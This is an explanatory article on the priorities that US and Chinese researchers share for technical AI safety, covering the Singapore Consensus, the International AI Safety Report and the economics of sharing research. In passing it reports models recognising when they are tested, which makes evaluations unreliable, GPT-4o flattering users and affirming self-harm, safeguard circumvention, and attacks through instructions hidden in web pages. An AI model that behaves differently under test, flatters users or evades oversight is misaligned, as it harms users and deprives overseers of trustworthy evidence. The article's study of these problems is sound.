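# Shared Research Priorities for Technical AI Safety Among Rival States

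## Technical AI safety research and the states that compete over AI

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work meant to make AI systems trustworthy and their risks measurable. It differs from policy research, which deals with laws, institutions and incentives. Most current work concerns general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots that also write software. Unlike a chess program, these systems can do, or adapt to, a wide range of tasks. Universities, AI companies and AI safety institutes carry out the research. The institutes are government bodies that test advanced systems and study their risks.

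Scientists from states that compete over AI, especially the United States and China, have tried to agree on which safety problems most need work. The best-known result is the Singapore Consensus, a list of global research priorities that participants wrote after a conference in Singapore in April 2025 and revised after a second one in May 2026. How hard it is to agree depends on the kind of research. Some safety research gives a competitor little beyond a safer product, but a government may not want to share work that also makes AI systems more capable or touches on military secrets.

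### The kinds of research

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. One example is the uplift study, in which researchers give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use the model, and measure how much the model helped by comparing the groups' performance. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) list such studies among the priorities for biological and chemical security. They also warn that laboratory results transfer poorly to the real world, and that some models now show signs of recognising when they are being tested.

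Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour, goals and values match what people intend. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one, and further training pushes the model towards answers of the preferred kind. A model that follows instructions more closely is both safer and a better product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses this technique to illustrate a capability externality, a gain in AI capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety research.

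Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Training a modern AI model produces an enormous set of numbers, and its developers cannot tell just by reading them why the model answers as it does. An interpretability researcher might record the model's internal activity during an obvious test and during ordinary use, then look for a pattern that separates the two. A reliable pattern would help to show whether a model behaved well in an evaluation only because it recognized that it was being evaluated.

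Monitoring of deployed systems means watching an AI system after release and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Singapore documents call this combination of monitoring and intervention "control". A simple example is a filter, a separate program that reads users' questions to a chatbot and blocks those about biological weapons. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) uses such a filter to show that design and control overlap. Building the filter is a design task if the filter counts as part of the system, but the filter is a control if the system is only the language model.

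### Two meanings of verification

Engineers and arms controllers both talk about verification, and they mean different things by it.

Verification in the engineer's sense, called system verification, means showing that a system meets its specification, the definition of what it should do. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus define verification this way and summarize it as "did I build the system right?". Suppose a bank specifies that its AI agent may never move more than 500 dollars without a clerk's approval. Engineers who prove from the payment software's code that no instruction from the agent can bypass the limit have verified that part of the system. Validation addresses whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs, including whether 500 dollars was a sensible limit.

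In arms control, verification means establishing that what another party says about its own conduct is true. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods during the Cold War. In an AI counterpart, a state might declare that none of its developers has trained a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power, and inspectors would compare the declaration with tamper-proof records from the chips, ideally without seeing the model. This is called claims verification. Casper and Mindermann mention a similar idea, hardware that would let companies, or even states, prove that they are keeping their commitments without exposing proprietary information.

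A laboratory could fully verify a system and still have no way to convince a foreign government that it had done so. The ambiguity of "verification" also affects how to read the Singapore Consensus, by Tegmark and colleagues. The glossary in each edition gives only the engineering sense, but the passage on what competitors could safely share lists "certain verification mechanisms" and cites work by Bucknall and colleagues, whose historical model is nuclear verification. The passage more likely means that rivals should develop ways of checking on each other than that they should help each other prove their products sound, as the glossary would suggest.

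### Agendas, reports and agreements

A research agenda is a list of problems that its authors think researchers should work on, usually with some indication of which are most urgent. It is easy to confuse with a report on the state of knowledge, which summarises what researchers have already found, or with a policy agreement, which commits its parties to do or refrain from something.

The problem of models that recognise tests illustrates the difference between a statement of evidence, a research agenda and a policy agreement. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models distinguish test settings from real use more often than before, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Casper and Mindermann add an item to the research agenda by calling for evaluations that still work on such models. A treaty that obliged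 states to hold back any model until it had passed such an evaluation would be a policy agreement. The Singapore Consensus contains no such obligation, and Casper and Mindermann describe it as "not a policy document".

Signatories to a shared agenda also commit to fairly little. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for when parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals that each pursues independently and in parallel. They use "collaboration" for when parties pursue shared goals jointly, and "cooperation" for both, though they note that scholars have not settled on a common usage. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed their intent to guide AI in a way that "harnesses its benefits for good", but took on no joint work to bring this about.

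One example of collaboration is a joint safety research and testing exercise by the US and UK AI safety institutes, in which staff from both worked on the same task. Such joint work demands more of each side and depends on both institutes functioning. By November 2026 the American institute had no head, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026).

By these definitions, a shared research agenda is mostly coordination. Writing it takes some joint effort, but afterwards a laboratory in Shanghai and one in Boston can both work on its first item without exchanging data, code or staff. Most of the worries about secrets and capability externalities concern collaboration, which would be a further step.

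### Why the United States and China

Bucknall and colleagues call the United States and China the two leading global AI powers. If either country ignored a safety method, many of the most advanced AI systems would not use it. Each country also has strong reasons to worry about what the other might gain from helping to develop such a method.

Despite their countries' rivalry, American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign collaborators for American researchers, though most American safety research has no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated far less. Their presidents did not discuss AI at a meeting until 2023, and Bucknall and colleagues add that American export controls on advanced chips, which Washington designed to protect its lead in AI, have affected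 official cooperation.

The main events up to the second Singapore conference were these:

- November 2023: the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Thirty nations, the United States and China among them, agreed to support an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva. In the same month the scientists behind the international report published an interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024).
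- November 2024: the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- January 2025: the first full International AI Safety Report appeared, shortly before a summit in Paris.
- April 2025: more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on the 26th. The first Singapore Consensus followed on 8 May, the date on Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).
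- February 2026: the second International AI Safety Report appeared on the 3rd, as Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) noted, ahead of a summit in New Delhi.
- May 2026: the second Singapore conference met on the 18th and 19th, with participants from 13 countries. The revised Consensus came out in July.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a counterpart to the Singapore agenda that covers the state of knowledge. After the Bletchley summit, the British government commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and provided a secretariat through its AI safety institute. The report was modeled on the work of the UN's climate panel, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

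In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) led 96 experts in reviewing the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and which techniques can reduce them. The writers had full discretion over the content and recommended no policies. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, partly to complement a new scientific panel at the United Nations.

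The Singapore documents take their structure from this report. Its first edition has chapters on identifying and assessing risk, training more trustworthy models, and monitoring and intervention. Tegmark and colleagues divide their research topics in nearly the same way, into risk assessment, development and control. They describe the arrangement as defence in depth, which means layering imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. The report's second edition added a chapter on societal resilience, and the 2026 Consensus then made resilience a fourth area.

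The two Singapore documents also give different figures for how many governments backed the International AI Safety Report. Tegmark and colleagues wrote in 2025 that 33 governments did, while Casper and Mindermann wrote in 2026 that 29 national governments did. Only one government withdrew its support, although the figures differ by four.

The rest of the gap comes from a change in counting. The advisory panel for the first report had nominees from 30 countries and from the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, which makes 33 governments if the three organisations are counted as governments. The panel for the second report had nominees from the same three organisations and from 29 countries. The United States is the only member of the first panel missing from the second, and China is on both.

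The United States seems to have left the panel of the *International AI Safety Report* months after the Trump administration took office. The American nominee for the first report was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. The British government's list of panel members dated 4 July 2025 still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department. A November 2025 update to the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) still put the number of countries at 30, though that wording may have been out of date. The United States was no longer on the panel by 3 February 2026.

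Bengio confirmed at the time that the American government had declined to support the second report. He said it had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, and the reason remains unknown.

The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. At the New Delhi summit a few weeks later, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, said that his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He also recalled with approval that Vice President Vance had sought, at the 2025 Paris summit, to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

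A general retreat from international bodies is therefore the most natural guess, but it does not fit perfectly, because a survey of evidence that recommends no policies is not global governance in any ordinary sense. American officials had also read drafts, so they may have objected to something in the text.

The practical loss was small, because a government that backs the report only nominates someone to a panel, which gives technical feedback that the writers are free to reject. Each edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the supporting governments. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon helped to write the second edition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among its reviewers. Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company among the reviewers of the first edition, is not listed among those of the second.

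## What the Singapore Consensus says and how it was written

The first Singapore Consensus began as a draft by eight academics who planned the conference of 26 April 2025. They were Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of Mila, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

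The draft drew largely on existing work. The Singapore Consensus names the first International AI Safety Report as a source, along with thirteen earlier agendas and surveys. Some of these came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, others from the UK's AI safety institute and from NIST, the American government's standards agency. All the participants received the draft, and the writers revised it over several rounds in response to written comments and in-person discussion. The final text appeared twelve days after the conference, so participants probably had more influence over particular items than over the overall design.

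Five people coordinated the writing: Tegmark, Sören Mindermann, Stephen Casper, and two officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital sector. Two members of the planning committee came from Chinese institutions, but none of the writing coordinators did.

### Who took part in 2026

The second conference, in May 2026, again drew more than 100 participants. Its steering committee had fourteen members (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), including all eight original planners. Among the newcomers were Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing. The number of members from Chinese institutions rose to five. Oskar Galeev, also of Concordia AI, joined Casper and Mindermann as a lead writer, so a Chinese organisation helped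 draft the text as well as comment on it.

The contributor lists changed in a similar way. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came from universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and publicly backed laboratories, and none came from a large Chinese technology company. The 2026 list includes staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had people on both lists, as did the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes and the European Union's AI Office.

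No US federal body appears on the 2025 list or among the affiliations that the 2026 list shows. The only American government employee in 2025 worked for New York City's technology office. Federal agencies had some influence through their publications, since NIST's research agenda informed the first edition and the 2026 companion report repeatedly cites NIST's guidance on AI agents. The Chinese state was closer to the process in 2026, when two contributors worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research academy under the industry ministry. Any Chinese–American agreement in these documents therefore involves American scientists and companies, but not the US federal government.

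### The research areas

Risk assessment means finding out how severe a harm could be and how likely it is. This is difficult at a basic level because the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower limit on how badly a system could behave. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025 the company's tests missed how readily the model flattered and agreed with people, and it went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. A clean test result may mean the model is safe or the test was too weak, and researchers often cannot tell which.

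Outside testers also need access to the model, which developers are reluctant to give. Both editions therefore call for research on double-blind evaluation, in which the tester cannot see the model's parameters and the developer cannot see exactly which tests the tester runs. Engineers know that such arrangements are possible, but they have yet to determine how much access each kind of test requires or to build systems efficient enough for routine use. Such systems would be especially useful between rivals, because a foreign tester could examine a model without being able to copy it.

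Bengio and colleagues consider forecasting from usage data a neglected subject in risk assessment. As an example, they cite an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT discussion forum, where talk of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press covered it.

The Singapore Consensus divides development, which covers the methods engineers apply before release, into specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking the result. Specification is difficult because a chatbot trained to say things that users approve of may learn to pander to their opinions. On building, Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it the missing knowledge as models treated with methods that developers apply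 after the main training. Researchers do not yet know which other capabilities this works for.

Methods for checking AI systems are less developed. Engineers can put a numerical bound on the chance that a jet engine fails. Several research programmes aim at something similar for AI, but no one can yet do this for a frontier model. Bengio and colleagues are also cautious about interpretability because it is still unclear how often its techniques work better than simpler ways of diagnosing a model. In a large public competition in 2025, participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in commercial use.

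The third area is control. Nearly all leading AI systems already have some monitoring, though its quality varies. The harder problem is how to oversee a system that is more capable than its overseers. Developers increasingly give part of the oversight to other AI systems, but nobody has verified that those are trustworthy either. Bengio and colleagues add that better oversight can also help companies build systems too powerful for people to monitor reliably, and they warn against "safetywashing", which means using safety to justify work that brings no net safety benefit.

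Societal resilience means preparing society for failures that the other three areas don't prevent. In 2025 it took up one paragraph at the end of the control chapter. Bengio and colleagues made it a fourth area because incidents of misuse and malfunction had grown despite efforts to prevent them. Its research problems include screening orders for synthetic DNA, patching vulnerable software in critical infrastructure faster, labelling AI-generated images in ways that survive editing, and giving AI agents identifiers so that investigators can trace their actions. The area also covers AI use inside the developers' own companies. Outsiders know little about how far AI systems now automate AI research, and even basic measures of this automation do not exist.

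The 2026 edition omits some topics from 2025. Tegmark and colleagues had asked for defences against harmful distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate a more capable one and so acquires some of its abilities. The 2026 edition does not include this item or explain why. Such defences protect the public, but they also protect a company's lead over its competitors, so they are a poor fit for an agenda shared by rivals. The omission may also simply be a result of editing.

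### What the 2026 edition made urgent

The first of three new priorities is misuse. By 2026 several developers had reported that their tests could no longer rule out a "high" level of risk from biological misuse. New models had also raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. This helps defenders if they can patch quickly, but otherwise it helps attackers. Sexual abuse imagery had also spread. Bengio and colleagues cite a UNICEF figure of 1.2 million children in 11 countries who said someone had turned their pictures into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

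The second topic is open-weight models, which Bengio and colleagues put 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability. A company that runs its own model can filter requests and block abusive users, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch the filters off or retrain it. Attempts to make a model permanently forget dangerous knowledge have not worked well so far, and the best methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, which is a small amount. Bengio and colleagues also credit open-weight models with spreading power more widely and making safety research easier. They ask for worst-case tests before release and more work on resilience afterwards, but do not recommend a ban.

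The third priority concerns systems that resist oversight. When Apollo Research, a testing organisation, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model often remarked that it was in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Bengio and colleagues want evaluations that still work on models that can tell they are being tested, as well as ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

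The 2026 edition warns that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible "within months or years", and that better evaluations of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months. It gives no probability for either, and "months or years" is too wide a range to help a funder decide what to pay for first.

### The companion report on AI agents

The 2026 conference also produced a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human supervision. It deals with practice more than research. Bengio and colleagues went through developers' documentation, academic papers, standards and government guidance, and sorted the recommendations into ten principles:

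- **Least privilege:** give an agent only the permissions that its current task requires.
- **Traceable identity:** make it possible to establish which agent acted and on whose authority.
- **Auditability:** keep records from which an investigator can reconstruct the agent's actions.
- **Validated deployment:** match the tests before release to the agent's autonomy and the sensitivity of its work.
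- **Adversarial resilience:** prepare for attacks, for instance through instructions that someone hides in a web page.
- **Multi-agent stability:** guard against failures that arise or spread when agents interact.
- **Runtime assurance:** check that an agent in use still behaves as it did when it passed its tests.
- **Interruptibility:** let people pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions by means that the agent cannot tamper with.
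- **Legibility:** make the agent's decisions understandable to its users and to other people whom they affect.
- **Human oversight:** require a human decision where an action is risky or hard to undo.

Official advice in different countries has become similar, for example on least privilege. Singapore's IMDA and China's industry ministry both recommend it for agents, and NIST has suggested graded levels of trust for the tools agents use. Chinese and American companies have also worked on it together. Alibaba, Cisco and Okta wrote a framework for controlling agents' access.

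This is decent evidence that Chinese and American bodies recommend similar things. It is weaker evidence about what companies do, because much of it consists of documents that companies publish about their own products. Human oversight shows how recommendations and practice can differ. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both warned of approval fatigue, in which users see so many requests for confirmation that they start to click yes without reading. An auditor would still find an approval step in a system with this problem.

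Bengio and colleagues call the findings exploratory. The ten principles cover agents that malfunction or have been compromised or misused, but they leave out the large risk of an agent that works exactly as built and effectively pursues the wrong goal.

### Areas of mutual interest

Both editions call some research an "area of mutual interest" for competitors. The phrase refers to work by Bucknall and colleagues, who judge research areas by the risks of cooperating on them. Tegmark and colleagues defined it as research and information that it would be in developers' own interest to share widely. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues redefined it as research and information on which developers can collaborate with minimal downside risk. The newer definition is easier to meet, because research can be harmless to share even when developers have little reason to share it.

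Aviation is the model in both cases. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards, where secrecy would give them little competitive advantage. AI developers are said to be in the same position, because everyone suffers when an AI system causes an accident or helps a criminal.

The comparison with Boeing and Airbus works best for accidents. If one manufacturer reports a faulty part, the other can inspect its own aircraft and nobody is worse off. But a detailed report of how someone misused an AI model could help someone else repeat it. Boeing and Airbus also come from allied countries, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what governments would allow between military rivals.

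The writers of the two editions mark the following items as areas of mutual interest, or in one case as a "shared global interest":

| Item | Edition | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations | Both | No country or organisation gains from AI incidents or from helping malicious actors |
| Risk assessment, "in many cases" | 2026 | No separate reason, though major decisions about release depend on it |
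| Carefully defined risk thresholds, the points at which a risk demands action | Both | Companies and governments may gain from sharing them even with competitors |
| Assessment of dangerous capabilities | Both; only "some research" in 2025 | A warning about a dangerous system lets others reduce the risk (2025); better evaluations may be critical within months (2026) |
| Records and reporting of serious incidents | Both | Everyone can learn from failures, as aircraft makers do from accident data |
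| Assessment of risk-management frameworks | 2025 | Developers can learn from each other's best practices and failures |
| Filters that remove harmful content from training data | 2026 | They are easy to share, and no developer benefits from having the content |
| Risk management for open-weight models | 2026 | The models cross borders, allow misuse that nobody can monitor, and escape any single developer's control |
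| Hardware that can prove what computing is taking place | 2026 | States could check each other's commitments without exposing intellectual property |
| Standard protocols for AI agents | 2026 | They work only if the whole industry adopts them |

The companion report ends with a similar appeal, arguing that developers, regulators and other parties have a mutual interest in making their safety controls compatible because none of them has complete information.

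The argument for sharing data filters is convincing for child abuse material, because a developer gives away almost nothing by sharing such a filter. It is slightly less convincing for biological weapons, because a precise filter also shows which information matters. The argument about hardware depends on technology that engineers have not yet made efficient or built into data centres. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues had already written that such hardware might help to verify international agreements, but they did not mark it as an area of mutual interest. The papers from both years also say that they do not mark every example, so an item's absence from the table does not mean that the writers thought it unsafe to share.

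### What the writers would hold back

Neither edition names a whole research area that rivals should keep to themselves. The most specific reservation is in the 2025 passage on dangerous capabilities, where Tegmark and colleagues say that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system, as opposed to testing them, could be sensitive to share. A technique that makes a model better at planning a cyberattack during a test would also help someone plan a real one.

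The 2026 edition has no such reservation. Bengio and colleagues call for more reliable methods of eliciting harmful capabilities, and in the same passage they describe better evaluations of those capabilities as a shared global interest. Read literally, this includes work that the first edition called sensitive among the things worth sharing. The writers may have changed their minds, or they may have lost the caveat when they merged two older passages on evaluation into one.

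The 2026 edition instead has a broad exception in its executive summary, which says that research on managing AI's risks is often an area of mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". This exception covers trade secrets but does not mention military secrets or export controls, which are more likely to decide what a government permits.

A few narrower limits apply to materials rather than fields of research. Both papers say outside testing should protect developers' intellectual property, and Tegmark and colleagues mention the theft of models as a specific danger. They also want evaluators to keep test materials secure so that developers cannot game the tests. This reason for withholding materials from a competitor is unrelated to national rivalry, since it would apply equally to two companies in the same country.

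### What kind of consensus it is

The writers collected proposals, circulated drafts and kept what they took to be points of broad agreement. Neither edition contains a record of a vote, a ranked list, a research budget or a dissenting statement. On the conference website, the organisers describe identifying and prioritising research areas as a key goal of the first conference, but the writers did much less prioritising than identifying. The organisers also call the result a living document that is still open to comment.

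The 2026 edition goes a little further, with a guide to the most urgent research under seven policy headings, such as child safety and cyber misuse. However, each heading has several priorities, and the guide does not rank them. A ministry that could fund only one project could not use the guide to choose between DNA screening and tests that models cannot recognise as tests.

The 2025 edition states that contributors gave their views as individuals and did not necessarily speak for their employers. The 2026 contributor list has no such note, but nothing in the document commits the employers to anything. The name of Alibaba or OpenAI on the list is evidence that an employee took part, but not that the company has agreed to fund the research or share the results.

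Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities in their conclusion, but they concede that not all contributors agreed on how to prioritise the research objectives. They do not say who disagreed or about what. They also acknowledge that the contributors wrote in English and represented only some parts of the world. In the first edition, Tegmark and colleagues are more open about one dispute. They quote the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts think a loss of human control over AI within several years is likely, while others find it implausible. They conclude that the question needs better research, which people on both sides could accept.

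This kind of agreement is fairly easy to reach because the list has no budget, so adding one person's favourite topic takes nothing away from anyone else's. A long list can satisfy people who would disagree about how to spend the first ten million dollars. The consensus is probably real but limited. Researchers from competing countries looked at the same list and were willing to have their names printed with it, but they were not asked how they would divide scarce money.

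The lack of a vote matters more where the 2026 document goes beyond research. Bengio and colleagues urge the leaders of the AI powers to agree to share information and collaborate on research, and say that framing AI progress as an adversarial race between global powers serves no nation's population. Many contributors may believe this, including some whose employers are racing, but readers can't tell from the document how many do.

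## The case for one research agenda shared by all

The appeal to share safety research is older than the Singapore Consensus. In 2023, a group of Chinese and Western scientists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety wrote that AI safety is a global public good. They wanted governments and companies to invest in it, "with advances in safety shared widely". CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, published their statement in its release *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

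The group met again in Venice in September 2024 and argued for cooperation on safety because the risks are global. Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang attended, and all four later sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore conference. Gardels reprinted the group's recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Tsinghua AIR, an AI institute in Beijing, summarised them as suggesting that states carve out safety as an area of academic and technical cooperation, which implies that the states would go on competing over everything else.

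People close to the Chinese government use similar language. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, spoke in September 2026 of "a need, a growing need, for cooperation" on AI, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argued that no country can resolve AI's risks on its own. It also accused "certain forces in Washington" of using those risks as a pretext for chip export controls.

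*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful treatment of the public-good idea. Its sixteen authors include people from Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Concordia AI, Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They examine the idea without recommending a particular policy, so they are less committed to it than the scientists who signed the statements. Casper and Mindermann cite their work when defining areas of mutual interest. The support is not quite independent, because three of the sixteen (Brian Tse, Kwan Yee Ng and Imane Bello) also helped to steer or write the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

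### Which safety outputs are public goods

A public good is non-rivalrous, meaning that one party's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from benefiting. Fish in the ocean are open to anyone with a boat, but each fish caught is gone. A satellite network can serve one more customer without harming the rest, but its owner can lock out people who don't pay. A stable climate and a low risk of world war have both properties.

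Markets tend to supply too little AI safety because a company that makes its models safer pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers.

A world in which AI systems are safe and controllable fits the definition of a public good well. Blomquist and colleagues separate this good from the tools that help provide it, such as standards and tests, and note that the tools may be rivalrous or excludable.

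- **A published method** comes closest to a pure public good. A laboratory in Shanghai can use a training technique without taking it away from one in Boston, and after publication nobody can call it back. Before publication its owner can keep it secret. Using it also takes computing power and skilled staff, which are both scarce and easy to withhold.
- **A test suite** is more awkward. Any number of people can run the same test, but a developer who trains a model on the questions spoils the test for everyone. Testers can prevent this by keeping the questions private, and then the suite is excludable. They could still publish how they built it.
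- **An incident report** is non-rivalrous, and non-excludable once it is out. The trouble comes earlier, since the company that reports a failure bears the embarrassment and perhaps the lawsuits, while its competitors learn the lesson for free.
- **A safer model** is usually a private product. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to theirs in China. An open-weight model is available to everyone, but even a closed one can provide a public benefit, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack protects people who have never used it.

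Reduced AI risk and much published safety knowledge are global public goods, but safety tests and products are only partly so. This doesn't by itself mean that states should share their methods, since a government could reduce the risk from its own country's models without publishing anything.

Countries' safety efforts can combine in different ways. Blomquist and colleagues describe some problems as "single best-shot", where one breakthrough can serve everybody, and others as "weakest link", where the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. Finding a reliable way to check a model looks like a best-shot problem, but getting developers to use it is closer to a weakest-link problem, since one careless developer can endanger people everywhere. A state that finds such a method therefore has a selfish reason to give it to the developer it worries about most.

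### A study that neither state would fund alone

Suppose a safety study costs $10 million and its result is worth $8 million to each of two states. Neither state would fund the study alone, because it would lose $2 million. If they split the cost, each pays $5 million and gains $3 million overall.

| Arrangement | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pays | 0 | 0 |
| A pays for everything and publishes | −2 | +8 |
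| Each pays half | +3 | +3 |
| Each pays half but loses 4 by helping a competitor | −1 | −1 |

Each state would prefer that the other pay for the study, because the result is worth 8 to a state that gets it free and only 3 to one that shares the cost. This free-rider problem goes away if the study starts only after both have put in 5, since a state that refuses then gets nothing. A pooled fund could work this way. The scientists in Venice proposed international funds for research on safety and verification, which would eventually grow to a third of AI research and development spending. That target is very ambitious, since governments have yet to agree on even a small fund.

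Rivalry can reduce these gains, because the result might make a competitor's products more attractive or let its armed forces adopt AI sooner. If each state loses L from this, its gain from splitting the cost falls from 3 to 3 − L. Each state still gains 1 if L is 2 and is indifferent if L is 3. Above 3, both refuse, even though the study would still produce 16 units of direct benefit for a cost of 10.

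The losses may also be unequal. If A loses 5 by helping B and B loses nothing by helping A, an equal split of the cost leaves A 2 worse off. But B could pay 7.5 and A 2.5, and then each would gain 0.5. Some division of the cost leaves both better off as long as the two losses add up to less than 6. In practice, B would have to believe A's account of its loss, and A has an incentive to exaggerate it.

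Much of the dispute over sharing is about the size of L. People who favour broad sharing think it is usually small. Casper and Mindermann write that sharing much of what researchers learn often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". Max Tegmark made the same point about companies, telling Davies (2025) in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that they "don't have to share their secret sauce". A small L is plausible for incident reports but less obvious for a training technique that also makes a model more useful, and the public-good argument alone cannot settle such cases.

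Some research needs no bargain. If the study were worth 12 to one state, that state would pay the full cost of 10 and still gain 2. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors in this position, and think great powers may sometimes be among them. Such a state would still have to decide whether to publish the result.

### What a state gains from a safer competitor

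The figure of 8 covers only what a state gains by using the result at home. A state may also gain when its competitor uses the result. Tegmark told Davies that rival governments "don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries". If the competitor's safer systems are worth an extra 1 to each state, the bargain holds for any loss below 4 instead of 3.

Some evidence suggests that the United States and China are exposed to each other's AI mistakes. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, looked at OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach many AI models. Chinese models grew from a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. American companies use them too. Yang contrasts this with nuclear arsenals, which belong to a few states and sit in known places under a chain of command. One marketplace may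 not represent all AI use, but the figures suggest that a flaw in a Chinese model could quickly cause problems in the United States.

Casper and Mindermann add that a few prominent incidents anywhere can also harm other countries indirectly, by making people everywhere uneasy about a technology, so that even countries with careful developers lose some of its benefits. They cite history as support but give no example.

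The accident argument is stronger for harms that cross borders. Americans suffer little direct harm if a chatbot makes Chinese users emotionally dependent on it, but a dangerous virus made with a model's help could easily spread between countries. The argument therefore best supports joint work on catastrophic misuse, although that is also the area where a careless publication could do the most damage.

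### Duplicated work and comparable results

Rivals who do not share research may also pay for the same work twice. If the study in the example were worth 12 to each state, both would fund it separately and together spend 20 on a result that costs 10. The duplication would also keep skilled researchers, who are scarce, from doing other work. Blomquist and colleagues quote a United Nations advisory body that wanted to pool scientific knowledge globally for this reason, across "fragmented and duplicative efforts".

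The savings may be smaller than the example suggests, because rivals already read each other's papers. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a Concordia AI estimate that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. American researchers can use that work without any agreement. Pooling would save more on work that companies don't publish. Concordia also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results with any release in the past year.

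Some duplication is useful, because a second team may catch the first team's mistakes. A shared list of priorities doesn't divide the work, since everyone who agrees on the most urgent problem may start on it at once. The organisers of the first Singapore conference hoped that agreed priorities would "enable more effective R&D efforts", as Singapore AISI put it. To avoid duplication, though, the laboratories would also have to tell each other what they were working on.

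Common methods have a clearer advantage because they let laboratories compare results. Suppose a model tested in Beijing completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and another tested in London completes 40%. The London model may be more dangerous, or the London testers may have given it better tools and more time. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al., 2025) warns that evaluations of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple choices in the experiment. It calls for research on metrology, the science of measurement, to make results precise and repeatable.

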